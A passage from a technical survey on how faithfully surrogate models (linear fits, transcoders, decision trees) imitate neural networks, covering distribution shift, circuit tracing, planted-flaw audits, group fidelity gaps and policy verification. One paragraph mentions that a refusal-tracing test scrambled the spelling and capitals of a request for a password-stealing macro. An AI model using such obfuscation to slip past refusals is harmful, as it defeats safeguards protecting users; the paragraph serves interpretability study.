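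String length may account for part of this difference. The familiar structures were at most 30 brackets long, since long sequences seldom recur by chance. Friedman and colleagues therefore kept a separate set of new structures of up to 32 brackets, and the surrogates still attended to the wrong positions on these. They were usually off by an even number of positions. The simplified vectors still showed whether a depth was odd or even, but they made exact depths harder to tell apart.

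A surrogate with eight directions often failed on strings of depth 11 and 12, where the original model succeeded. The two models made similar mistakes up to depth ten, but not beyond it. The surrogate could therefore help explain why the model failed at some familiar depths, but it was misleading about new depths.

Friedman and colleagues also tried one-hot attention, which gives all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket and needs no data to fit. It matched the original on familiar and new structures and was slightly more accurate on the deeper strings. On those strings, the original often gave the right bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over the others. For example, if the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and three brackets of another type get 20% each, the original may predict the other type, while the one-hot version uses only the right bracket.

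An auditor who studied the one-hot version to learn when the model fails would be too optimistic. Studying the four-direction version to learn what the model can do would lead the auditor to underestimate the model.

### Code in other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They used SVD to simplify one attention head at a time (each layer had four) and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, among the characters the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant however many SVD directions they kept, though the test compared averages from only three training runs.

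The fidelity gap between Java and the other languages was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 directions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages, a gap of up to 14 percentage points. This head appeared to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Averaging over all heads and characters would have mostly hidden this gap.

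The Java training functions had brackets nested at most three deep, so Friedman and colleagues also tested functions with deeper nesting. They found no discernible gap on these, unlike on the bracket strings. They suggest that in code written by people, other features of the nearby text help predict a bracket's type, so a model can often predict it correctly without the exact depth.

In SCAN, an artificial dataset in which a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the word "jump" appeared only by itself in training but in longer instructions in the test. The surrogates again matched the original model about as well on these instructions as on familiar ones. Earlier work had found that models that generalise well represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs probably works for "jump" too. When the test outputs were longer than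 any in training, the surrogates matched the original slightly but consistently less well.

These results make it hard to predict which shifts will reduce a surrogate's fidelity. Greater depth reduced it for brackets but not for Java. Testing one shift can show that fidelity doesn't always carry over, but high fidelity on Go is weak evidence that it will hold under untested shifts. The models were also very small, with at most six layers, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

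### Why the simplified models fail

One explanation Friedman and colleagues offer is that they fitted the simplifications only to familiar data. The vectors for depth 15 may use directions that show little variation in strings no deeper than ten, and SVD discards those directions. Adding some deeper strings to the 1,000 used for fitting might have narrowed the gap.

More varied data may still not be enough, because SVD keeps the directions with the most variation, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most to the prediction. Suppose a large component of the vectors separates odd depths from even ones, and a small component separates depth 1 from depth 3. The large component is enough to identify the right bracket in a string that never goes beyond depth 2. In a deeper string, the small component is also needed to tell depth 1 from depth 3, so discarding it changes the answer. Friedman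 and colleagues compare this to pruned image classifiers, which lose accuracy mainly on images that people also find hard.

Fitting a surrogate to the unfamiliar inputs can introduce a different problem. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. The networks had been trained on graphs whose edges were either present or absent, but many explanation methods give edges fractional weights. One network classified a graph correctly until the researchers reduced some edge weights to 0.9 and others to 0.3. The researchers therefore trained a second network on both ordinary and reweighted graphs and explained that network instead of the original.

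The method gave better explanations on the paper's benchmarks. But the second network was trained on the correct labels, so it should be right on many reweighted graphs where the original network is wrong. That suits a user who wants to know which part of a molecule determines its class, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the original network handles unusual graphs.

### House prices and the difference between fidelity and accuracy

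Eshbaugh tested a linear surrogate under a simpler kind of shift. The target was a small network that predicts California house prices, trained only on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution. The tests then covered the middle group, the bottom tenth and the top tenth. RMSE is the typical size of a model's error on the true prices:

| Income group | Surrogate's R² against the network | Network's RMSE on prices | Surrogate's RMSE on prices |
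|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Top 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is about the same in the middle and top groups. Yet the surrogate predicts prices much less accurately than the network in the middle group and more accurately in the top group. To see how this can happen, let y be the true price. The surrogate's squared error is

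E[(g − y)²] = E[(f − y)²] + D + 2E[(g − f)(f − y)]

where D is the mean squared disagreement between surrogate and network. The last term depends on whether the surrogate departs from the network toward the true price or away from it, which no comparison of g with f can reveal.

A well-trained network's errors on familiar data are roughly unrelated to anything a model could compute from the inputs, so the last term is close to zero and disagreeing with the network makes the surrogate less accurate. In the top group, the surrogate's squared error is about 0.15 lower than the network's. Since D can't be negative, the last term must be −0.15 or lower, so the surrogate tends to differ from the network in the direction of the true price. The network was extrapolating badly, and the straight line happened to extrapolate better. The advantage may be partly luck, because Eshbaugh gives an uncertainty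 of 0.069 for the network's error in this group and the two models differ by only 0.086.

Eshbaugh attributes the low R² in the bottom group to the network being highly nonlinear there. But R² would also be lower, even with the same D, if the network's predictions varied less among poorer homes. The surrogate's squared error exceeds the network's by about 0.16 in the bottom group and by about 0.25 in the middle one. If the last term is near zero in both groups, D was smaller among the poorer homes. Reporting D along with R² would have settled this.

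### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Chlenski and colleagues define three levels of agreement between an open language model and the closed one it stands in for. Prediction fidelity (observational) compares the models' answers. Attribution fidelity (causal) compares how much those answers change when part of the input is deleted. Mechanistic fidelity (structural) compares what happens inside the models. They conclude that high prediction or mechanistic fidelity does not imply high attribution fidelity.

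Part of their evidence comes from splitting the effect of a deletion into its components. Deleting a sentence changes a model's final internal vector by some amount Δz. If v is the direction that separates "yes" from "no", the change in the model's log-odds is

Δz · v = |Δz| × |v| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. Among the open models, the median r² was 0.84 for the size of Δz but only 0.20 for cos θ. The models mostly agreed on which deletions caused a large internal change, but not on how far that change pushed the answer toward yes or no. Finer deletions made things worse. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median attribution fidelity fell from 0.45 to 0.17.

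Prediction fidelity also depended on the task, with a median of 0.72 on the yes-or-no questions but only 0.22 on WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two words fits a sentence. Validating an open model on the yes-or-no questions would therefore not justify using it to study a closed model's common-sense reasoning.

The study also looked for a way to tell when a surrogate can be trusted. With Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate for GPT-4o, the researchers ranked questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple rule based on shared words and 29% for chance. In the other two-thirds, Qwen's rate was 47%. Choosing the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not help, either for this pair of models or for the others tested. A user can compute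 the support ranking without access to GPT-4o, but would still have to check that it works on a new kind of question.

### Replacing parts of a language model with transcoders

Each layer of a transformer usually contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP. Its units, called features, far outnumber the MLP's neurons, but training keeps most of them inactive on any given token, and researchers can often describe what activates each one. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives a replacement model, a surrogate for the whole network except its attention.

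Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models at the AI company Anthropic using cross-layer transcoders. A feature in one of these reads the network's internal vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The imitated output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{j→ℓ} a_j

where a_j contains the activations of the features at layer j, W_{j→ℓ} holds their weights for layer ℓ, and the sum runs over layers up to ℓ. Training minimises the squared error in all the MLP outputs plus a penalty on active features.

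The largest transcoder for a small, 18-layer language model had ten million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, the reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

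A replacement model creates a distribution shift inside itself. Training uses internal vectors from the original network, but when the replacement runs, each later layer receives vectors that already contain the earlier layers' errors, so small errors can add up. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, and if each replacement had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, only about half the answers would stay the same.

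*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes three tests of how transcoders handle inputs that contain errors from earlier layers. The first runs the transcoders on clean vectors from the original network, the second runs them on vectors that include the earlier errors, and the third replaces one layer at a time. If every transcoder imitated its MLP exactly, all three tests would give similar results. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that, in image classifiers, replacing only the last few layers kept performance close to the original's, but replacing every layer for every part of the image made it worse.

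*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement, on 98.7% of tokens, between a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and its replacement model. Those tokens came from prompts for studying how AI agents use memory, a much narrower range of text than Ameisen and colleagues sampled. The two figures also come from different models and transcoders, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the prompts.

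### How much the error terms hide

To study a particular prompt, researchers usually correct the replacement model by adding an error term at each layer, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt. Because the correction guarantees this agreement, the agreement is no evidence of fidelity. The same problem arises when the line g(x) = x is used as a surrogate for max(0, x). At x = −1 the line is too low by 1, so adding 1 makes it exact there, but at x = −0.5 the corrected line gives 0.5 and the function gives 0.

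A better measure is how much of the output the features explain without the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues trace how each feature, input token and error term influences the output, and calculate a replacement score, which is the share of the influence that runs from the prompt's tokens through features instead of starting in an error term. In one of their examples, the score was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer. The completeness score, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit, was nearly the same for both (0.80 and 0.78). *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and on a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

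The error terms can dominate when a prompt is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an Office macro to find and steal passwords, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request. The model refused. When they tried to trace the refusal back to the request, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not explain what caused the refusal. They think this is unsurprising because such text is so unlike the transcoder's training data. This is only one prompt, but many auditors would want to understand how models handle disguised requests. The large error terms did show the researchers that the surrogate had failed, and anyone with white-box access can compute error terms for any prompt.

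### Matching the outputs by a different route

A transcoder can have small error terms and still work differently from its target. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, fitted a transcoder to a simple network that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. The transcoder normally recovered the network's own solution, which treats each input separately. Olah then made about 5% of the training data a single repeated vector, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on this vector and produced the whole output at once, although the target network has no such feature. Using one feature instead of three reduced the penalty on active features. The error on familiar data can remain low, but the transcoder may respond differently from the network to similar vectors that were not in the training data.

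Olah proposes comparing Jacobians as a remedy. A layer's Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalising differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the network removed the false feature, though it left some of the others a little distorted. Olah presents this as a preliminary result.

Measurements on real models suggest that the problem is common. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting points. When each had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. Most of such a transcoder's features therefore depend on its starting point.

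Their other main result is that accuracy in imitating each MLP is a poor guide to accuracy in imitating the whole model. Instead of using transcoders, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, about 50 per token, and applied a fitted linear correction. This reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately than the transcoders did, but the model's final predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not apply the correction, had found neurons worse on both measures. Most of Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests used only ordinary transcoders, so the results may not fully apply to cross-layer ones.

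Ameisen and colleagues checked cross-layer transcoders by changing the same internal values in the original network and in the corrected replacement model, which had matched the original perfectly before the change. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In subsequent layers, the effects diverged considerably, especially in size.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates a weakness specific to cross-layer transcoders, using a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder matched the network on all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer, because it had in effect stored a table of answers. A researcher who trusted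 it would think that the second layer contributed nothing of its own, yet the network can't compute the answer without that layer's one neuron.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's combined output vector. The penalty for a feature that writes with equal strength to four layers is roughly √4 = 2 times the penalty for one that writes to a single layer. The total penalty for four separate features would be about four times the single-layer penalty.

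In the comments on the online version of the work, one reader asked for a test on inputs other than true and false, and argued that an unfaithful surrogate matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers replied that two models can use different procedures and still agree on every input. Both points are reasonable, but the reader's test is closer to what an auditor needs, because a table of 16 answers gives no reason to expect the surrogate and the network to agree on a seventeenth input.

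The researchers also tested a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, which completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer transcoder suggests that the model simply memorised the text, while ordinary transcoders suggest that it combines memorised text with a general mechanism for continuing a list of present-tense verbs. The two accounts lead to different predictions for a licence the model has never seen, so the researchers wrote one. Suppressing the general mechanism's features shifted the model's prediction toward forms such as "publishing", much as it had changed "sell" to "selling" in the real licence. Memorisation can't explain an effect on a newly written text, so in this case the ordinary transcoders had found a mechanism that the cross-layer one missed.

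## Tests with planted flaws and on small subgroups

Nobody knows in advance what a correct explanation of an ordinary network should contain, so researchers can plant a flaw in the target network and check whether the surrogate reveals it or helps a person find it. Average fidelity does not test this, because a surrogate can miss a severe but rare error and still have a high average.

### How much a high R² can hide

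Suppose a surrogate matches its target exactly until someone adds a shift δ to the target's output in a share p of cases. If the surrogate has no way to represent the affected cases, the best it can do after refitting is to raise every prediction by pδ. It is then off by (1 − p)δ in the affected cases and by pδ in the others. The mean squared disagreement is

D = p(1 − p)²δ² + (1 − p)p²δ² = p(1 − p)δ²

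and R² falls by p(1 − p)δ² / Var(f).

Medical models often express risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the target's log-odds have a variance of 2, and an otherwise perfect surrogate is off by 5 log-odds in one case out of a thousand, its R² drops by only 0.0125 and stays above 0.98. But a difference of 5 log-odds multiplies the odds by about 148. For one patient in a thousand, the surrogate could give a 10% risk of death where the target gives 94%.

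A tester who lists the largest disagreements instead of averaging them will see this error, provided the test set contains an affected case. If the error affects 1 in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, by the 3/n rule.

### A blinded audit of stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in models trained on the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, from 25 facts recorded when each patient joined the trial. They made three flawed copies of each of the eight models, for a total of 32 models including the originals.

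In one copy of each model, they lowered the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. In another, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age. In the last, they added a sudden step of 1, up or down, at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It audited each model three times without being told that any flaws had been planted. It could run calculations and query the model on any invented patient, but could not see inside the model. It had to return a list of problems and a surrogate built from linear terms, products of two inputs, and hinges of the form max(0, x − k). Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first audit, and a program applied them. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

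For comparison, they fitted a more conventional surrogate with 42 terms, of the kind an analyst might use. They scored both on patients who joined the trial after those in the training data:

| Target | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², analyst | Mean absolute difference, GPT-6 Astra | Mean absolute difference, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
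| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

(An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The differences are in log-odds.)

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were more faithful but much longer, with a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang didn't test an analyst's surrogate of that length, so the extra terms may explain much of the advantage in faithfulness. They concede that a clinician could not take in a surrogate that long at a glance.

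Both surrogates were least faithful to the neural networks. When a network's log-odds have a variance of 2, an R² of 0.941 is compatible with an error of 5 log-odds in about one patient out of 200. Access to the weights made little difference. In separate audits of the two clean networks, the mean R² was 0.951 with access and 0.947 without.

The analyst's surrogate also shows that missing a flaw can lower R² only slightly. It has nearly the same form as the logistic regressions, so it should match the clean ones almost perfectly, but it has no term that can reproduce a planted subgroup or a sudden step. Its R² was still at least 0.968 on every logistic regression, including the flawed ones.

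### What the audit found and what it reported

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest reversal, which still changed the predictions for 18% of patients.

These figures come from the list of problems, so they don't show whether the surrogate itself contains the flaw. Two of the planted subgroups were defined by three conditions, which a surrogate limited to products of two inputs generally can't reproduce exactly. GPT-6 Astra reported both subgroups anyway, but someone who had only its surrogate might have missed them.

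Liu and Yang wrote a script to search for the flaws, and it found all 24. The script had an advantage in this comparison, because they knew which three kinds of flaw to search for and gave it a list of established risk factors. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who knows what kind of flaw to expect may not need a language model.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 655 of them (60%) failed the preset check, when Liu and Yang had expected about 10%. The check required an average effect of at least 0.25 log-odds, and they later sorted the failures into three groups:

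- 412 described something that was present on average but too small to pass. Nearly all were small steps in the two tree-based kinds of model, whose outputs consist of steps anyway.
- 79 described something that was true for at least 5% of patients but not on average.
- 164, or 15% of all the checkable reports, described something that the program could not find in the model.

GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs in which it found one. However, it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in six of those 21 runs, and in eleven the program could not find it in the model at all. A user would therefore need to check even the first item, which requires only more queries.

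Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 in the clean models, and 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Some of the rest were probably noise that the models had learned, and a faithful description has to include that noise.

The high detection rate applies to large flaws of three kinds. GPT-6 Astra's instructions didn't mention planted flaws, but they did include a request to look for problems of exactly those kinds, so the study doesn't show what the model would find without that hint. The study also covers only one language model and one dataset.

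All but one of the flaws changed the predictions for between 6% and 96% of the training patients. The exception reversed the effect of being unconscious. It changed only 1% of predictions, by an average of 3.85 log-odds, but GPT-6 Astra found it every time. Unconsciousness is rare among real patients, but it is a single yes-or-no input, so an auditor can switch it on in any invented patient. A flaw that appeared only when ten inputs took particular values would be much harder to find, because 25 inputs form almost 3.3 million sets of ten, compared with 300 pairs and 2,300 triples.

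### Flaws that nobody has announced

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds, and classified them with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animal. They then tested 15 methods, including LIME, that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the prediction. All of them gave weight to the background. LIME's highlighting had a visual similarity of 0.88 (where 1 means identical) to a reference map that covered only the background.

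The same methods did badly on a different flaw, wrong labels in the training data. The researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training images, then compared the highlighting for those images with the highlighting from a network trained on the correct labels. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a person would have little chance of spotting a wrong label from the highlighting.

They also asked 54 people to rate models as quality testers, from 1 (definitely don't sell) to 5 (definitely sell). The three explanation methods these people saw did not include LIME. The median ratings under the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. The testers rejected models with other flaws more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. That clue is missing when a flaw affects only inputs the tester never sees.

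In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading cues in X-rays and dog photographs, using a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They told only some of their 200 participants about the possible cues. Uninformed participants gave the flawed models a median rating of 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none, so the explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the models. Among informed participants, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. This method measures how strongly a model depends on a concept that the user has named in advance.

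The highlighting methods also flagged features the model didn't use. On dog photographs with a tag, one simple method's highlighting had a similarity of 0.71 to a map of the tag alone when the model relied on the tag, and 0.76 when it didn't. A viewer therefore couldn't tell from the highlighted tag whether the model used it. This study did not include LIME, so it is only indirect evidence about surrogates.

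*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of any type on this task. However, a good score would not show that people notice the cue, and the participants in the 2022 experiment mostly didn't notice it.

Tests like these can also make flaws look easier to detect than they are. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that researchers often show people only inputs that contain the flaw, which assumes that an auditor would have picked those inputs. If a flaw affects one input in a thousand and an auditor reads explanations for 50 random inputs, the chance that at least one involves the flaw is about 5%.

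These flaws all imitate accidental ones, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can deliberately build a classifier whose LIME explanations hide what drives its predictions.

### Fidelity for demographic groups

When an auditor can name a group in advance, measuring fidelity for that group separately is straightforward. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, did this for LIME on four datasets. The table shows how far the share of matching predictions for the worst-served group fell below the average, in percentage points:

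| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression as target | Neural network as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Average fidelity was above 85% throughout, so the averages did not reveal the 21.4-point gap. Global surrogates had the same problem. On the bar exam data, the fidelity of a decision tree fitted to the neural network was 11.5 points lower for the worst-served group than on average. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used different measures of quality and also found that gaps between groups were more likely when the target was complex and nonlinear.

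Surrogates are sometimes least faithful for the majority group. On the income data, fidelity to the neural network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but fidelity for the worse-served sex was only 6.9 points below the average. That sex must make up about two-thirds of the people, which pulls the average toward its own fidelity. Two-thirds of the people in this dataset are men, so the worse-served sex was men.

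A gap of zero can also be misleading. SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, had no gap on any dataset because its contributions add up to the target's prediction by construction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to some of the features, as people often do to keep explanations short. LIME's gaps also grew when it used fewer features.

They tried several ways to reduce the gaps. Refitting LIME with extra weight on the samples it had got wrong narrowed them on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one or two points remained. Giving each group equal numbers in the tree's training data mostly didn't help. Retraining the bar exam network to predict passes at similar rates for every race cut the tree's fidelity gap between groups from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the retrained network predicted a pass for more than 99% of students, so a surrogate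 could match it almost perfectly by always predicting a pass. Such a surrogate would do badly on a measure of how well it ranks students, and on that measure the tree's gap grew from 5.8 points to 7.0.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of these gaps using simulated data, in which they could vary one factor at a time. Reducing one group to as little as 5% of the training data produced a gap of at most 1.6 points in LIME's fidelity. Removing part of one group's range of inputs from the training data produced a gap of at most 4.5 points. The gap reached 27.6 points when the target was a neural network and the relationship between inputs and outcome differed strongly between the groups.

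With logistic regression as the target, the same difference produced a gap of no more than 0.6 points. This is probably because a logistic regression uses the same weights for everyone, so it can't learn a separate relationship for each group, and a linear surrogate can easily imitate it. The explanations are then equally faithful for each group, though the model may serve one group badly.

The size of a gap also depends on the details of the experiment. On the real income data, Mhasawade and colleagues found gaps of about 7 to 8 points between men and women for neural networks, while Balagopalan and colleagues had found a gap of 20.6 points.

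Similar gaps appear in explanations of language models. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six explanation methods, including LIME, on five small language models. They measured faithfulness mainly by removing or masking the words an explanation ranked as important and seeing how the prediction changed. They also measured how stable and simple the explanations were. Of 5,040 combinations of model, method, dataset, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female examples, and 54.8% showed a difference above the usual threshold for a small effect.

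The differences remained in models trained from scratch on pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she", so biased training data can't be the whole explanation. But these models' task was to identify the gender, so any difference between male and female sentences was also a difference between the two answers. A classifier may well give one answer by default and the other only when the input contains evidence for it. The results on criminal records are less open to this objection, because gender was only one input among several. In those tests, 63% of runs still showed a significant difference on the two standard measures of faithfulness, but fewer than 40% did on two measures that mask words partially instead of deleting them.

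Fidelity is hard to measure on small groups. Estimating a fidelity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 people from the group. The reoffending test set used by Balagopalan and colleagues contained about 615 defendants, so a group that makes up 1% of them would have about six members. Balagopalan and colleagues left out combinations of characteristics, such as race together with sex, because the samples would have been too small. Fidelity is easier to measure for such groups than accuracy, because a tester needs only more records and the target's predictions for them, and doesn't have to wait to learn who reoffends.

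## Formal verification, counterexample search and statistical guarantees

Random tests can show that a surrogate usually agrees with the network, but they can't show that a system never behaves in a particular way. Engineers who need that assurance can sometimes run the surrogate instead of the network, so that a proof about the surrogate applies to the system itself. Auditors who have to keep the network can use a surrogate to search for inputs on which the network misbehaves. Testers can also put a margin around the surrogate's output that contains the network's output with a stated probability.

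### Running the tree in place of the network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, a method for replacing a neural network controller with a decision tree. The network has learned by trial and error to collect reward, and it maps each state of the system, such as a ball's position and speed, to an action.

Fitting a tree to recordings of the network's games works badly, because one mistake by the tree can lead to a state that the network never reached, where the tree has no data. VIPER therefore builds on an older method called DAGGER. VIPER lets the current tree play, runs the network on every state the tree reaches, adds those states and the network's actions to the data, and fits a new tree. After a fixed number of rounds (80 for the Atari game Pong), it keeps the best tree.

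VIPER also samples some states more often than others. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward if the player takes action a in state s and the network chooses every action after that, and let V(s) be the same total when the network chooses the first action too. VIPER samples each state in proportion to

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. Where every action leads to the same reward, the weight is zero.

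Bastani and colleagues use an artificial game to show why counting disagreements between policies isn't enough. In one version, a player walks along a corridor with a 30-point prize just below a square near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. Always going left matches the best policy on all but about one step in 30, but it misses the step down and scores nothing. Always going right differs from the best policy almost everywhere, but scores nearly as much as the best policy does.

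The theorem about how well VIPER's imitator performs requires a convex loss function, which tree-fitting doesn't have. VIPER's trees are therefore not guaranteed to play well, and each one has to be tested or verified afterwards.

### What the proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for several tasks and tried to prove something about most of them:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Result |
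|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 | Never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | Size of the smallest change that alters the action, at five states |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | Pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 | Pole returns to upright from nearby states |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | No proof attempted |

Toy Pong has a paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other sides. The claim to be checked was that a ball starting in the upper half, with a vertical speed between 1 and 2, always returns to that range of positions and speeds within 40 steps. If so, the same argument applies after each return, and the paddle never misses. The decision tree controlling the paddle and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, so any violation of the claim would be a solution to linear inequalities joined by "and" and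 "or". Z3, a program that solves such problems, found a violation. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it.

The tree had played 50 test games perfectly, but this is weak evidence because, by the 3/n rule, 50 games without a loss only bound the rate of losing at 6%. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a node at the top that chose a safer action in the problem region. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no counterexample remained. The original network handled the first counterexample correctly, but the researchers could not tell whether others would defeat it.

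Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their decision tree never loses at Atari Pong because they had no equations for the game. Instead, they computed how much a state could change before the tree chose a different action. This measures how robust an action is to small disturbances, but a robust action can still be wrong. The computation took under three seconds per state. For comparison, they trained a neural network and ran Reluplex, a tool that verifies networks directly, on the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

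Both proofs for cart-pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, use approximations of the physics. The neural network and the tree extracted from it kept the pole up in every test, but neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore distilled the balancing tree from a classical controller. An engineer who needs a proof may have to consider provable behaviour as well as performance when choosing a controller to distil.

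### Smaller trees and better ones

When the tree is used in place of the network, its fidelity to the network no longer matters in itself, and imitation may not be the best way to build it. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, instead search directly for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward. Their method, OMDT, formulates the whole task and every possible tree as one optimisation problem and solves it with a standard solver.

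A test on 13 small tasks compared OMDT with VIPER, using trees with at most seven questions. Scores ran from 0 for random actions to 1 for the best possible policy. After two hours, OMDT had matched or beaten VIPER on 11 tasks, and on seven it had proved that no tree within the size limit could do better. On eight tasks, the small tree came close to the best policy of any size.

One of the largest failures of imitation came in a game of crossing a frozen lake on a 12-by-12 grid, where VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68. The teacher often walked through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy the teacher there. But the small tree never reached that side, and it fell into holes on the left because it didn't have enough leaves to avoid them. A larger tree could have copied the teacher on both sides.

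OMDT needs a complete description of the task, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator. OMDT's running time can also grow exponentially. The largest task, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, had only 2,424 states, but OMDT scored 0.43 on it after two hours, compared with 0.80 for VIPER.

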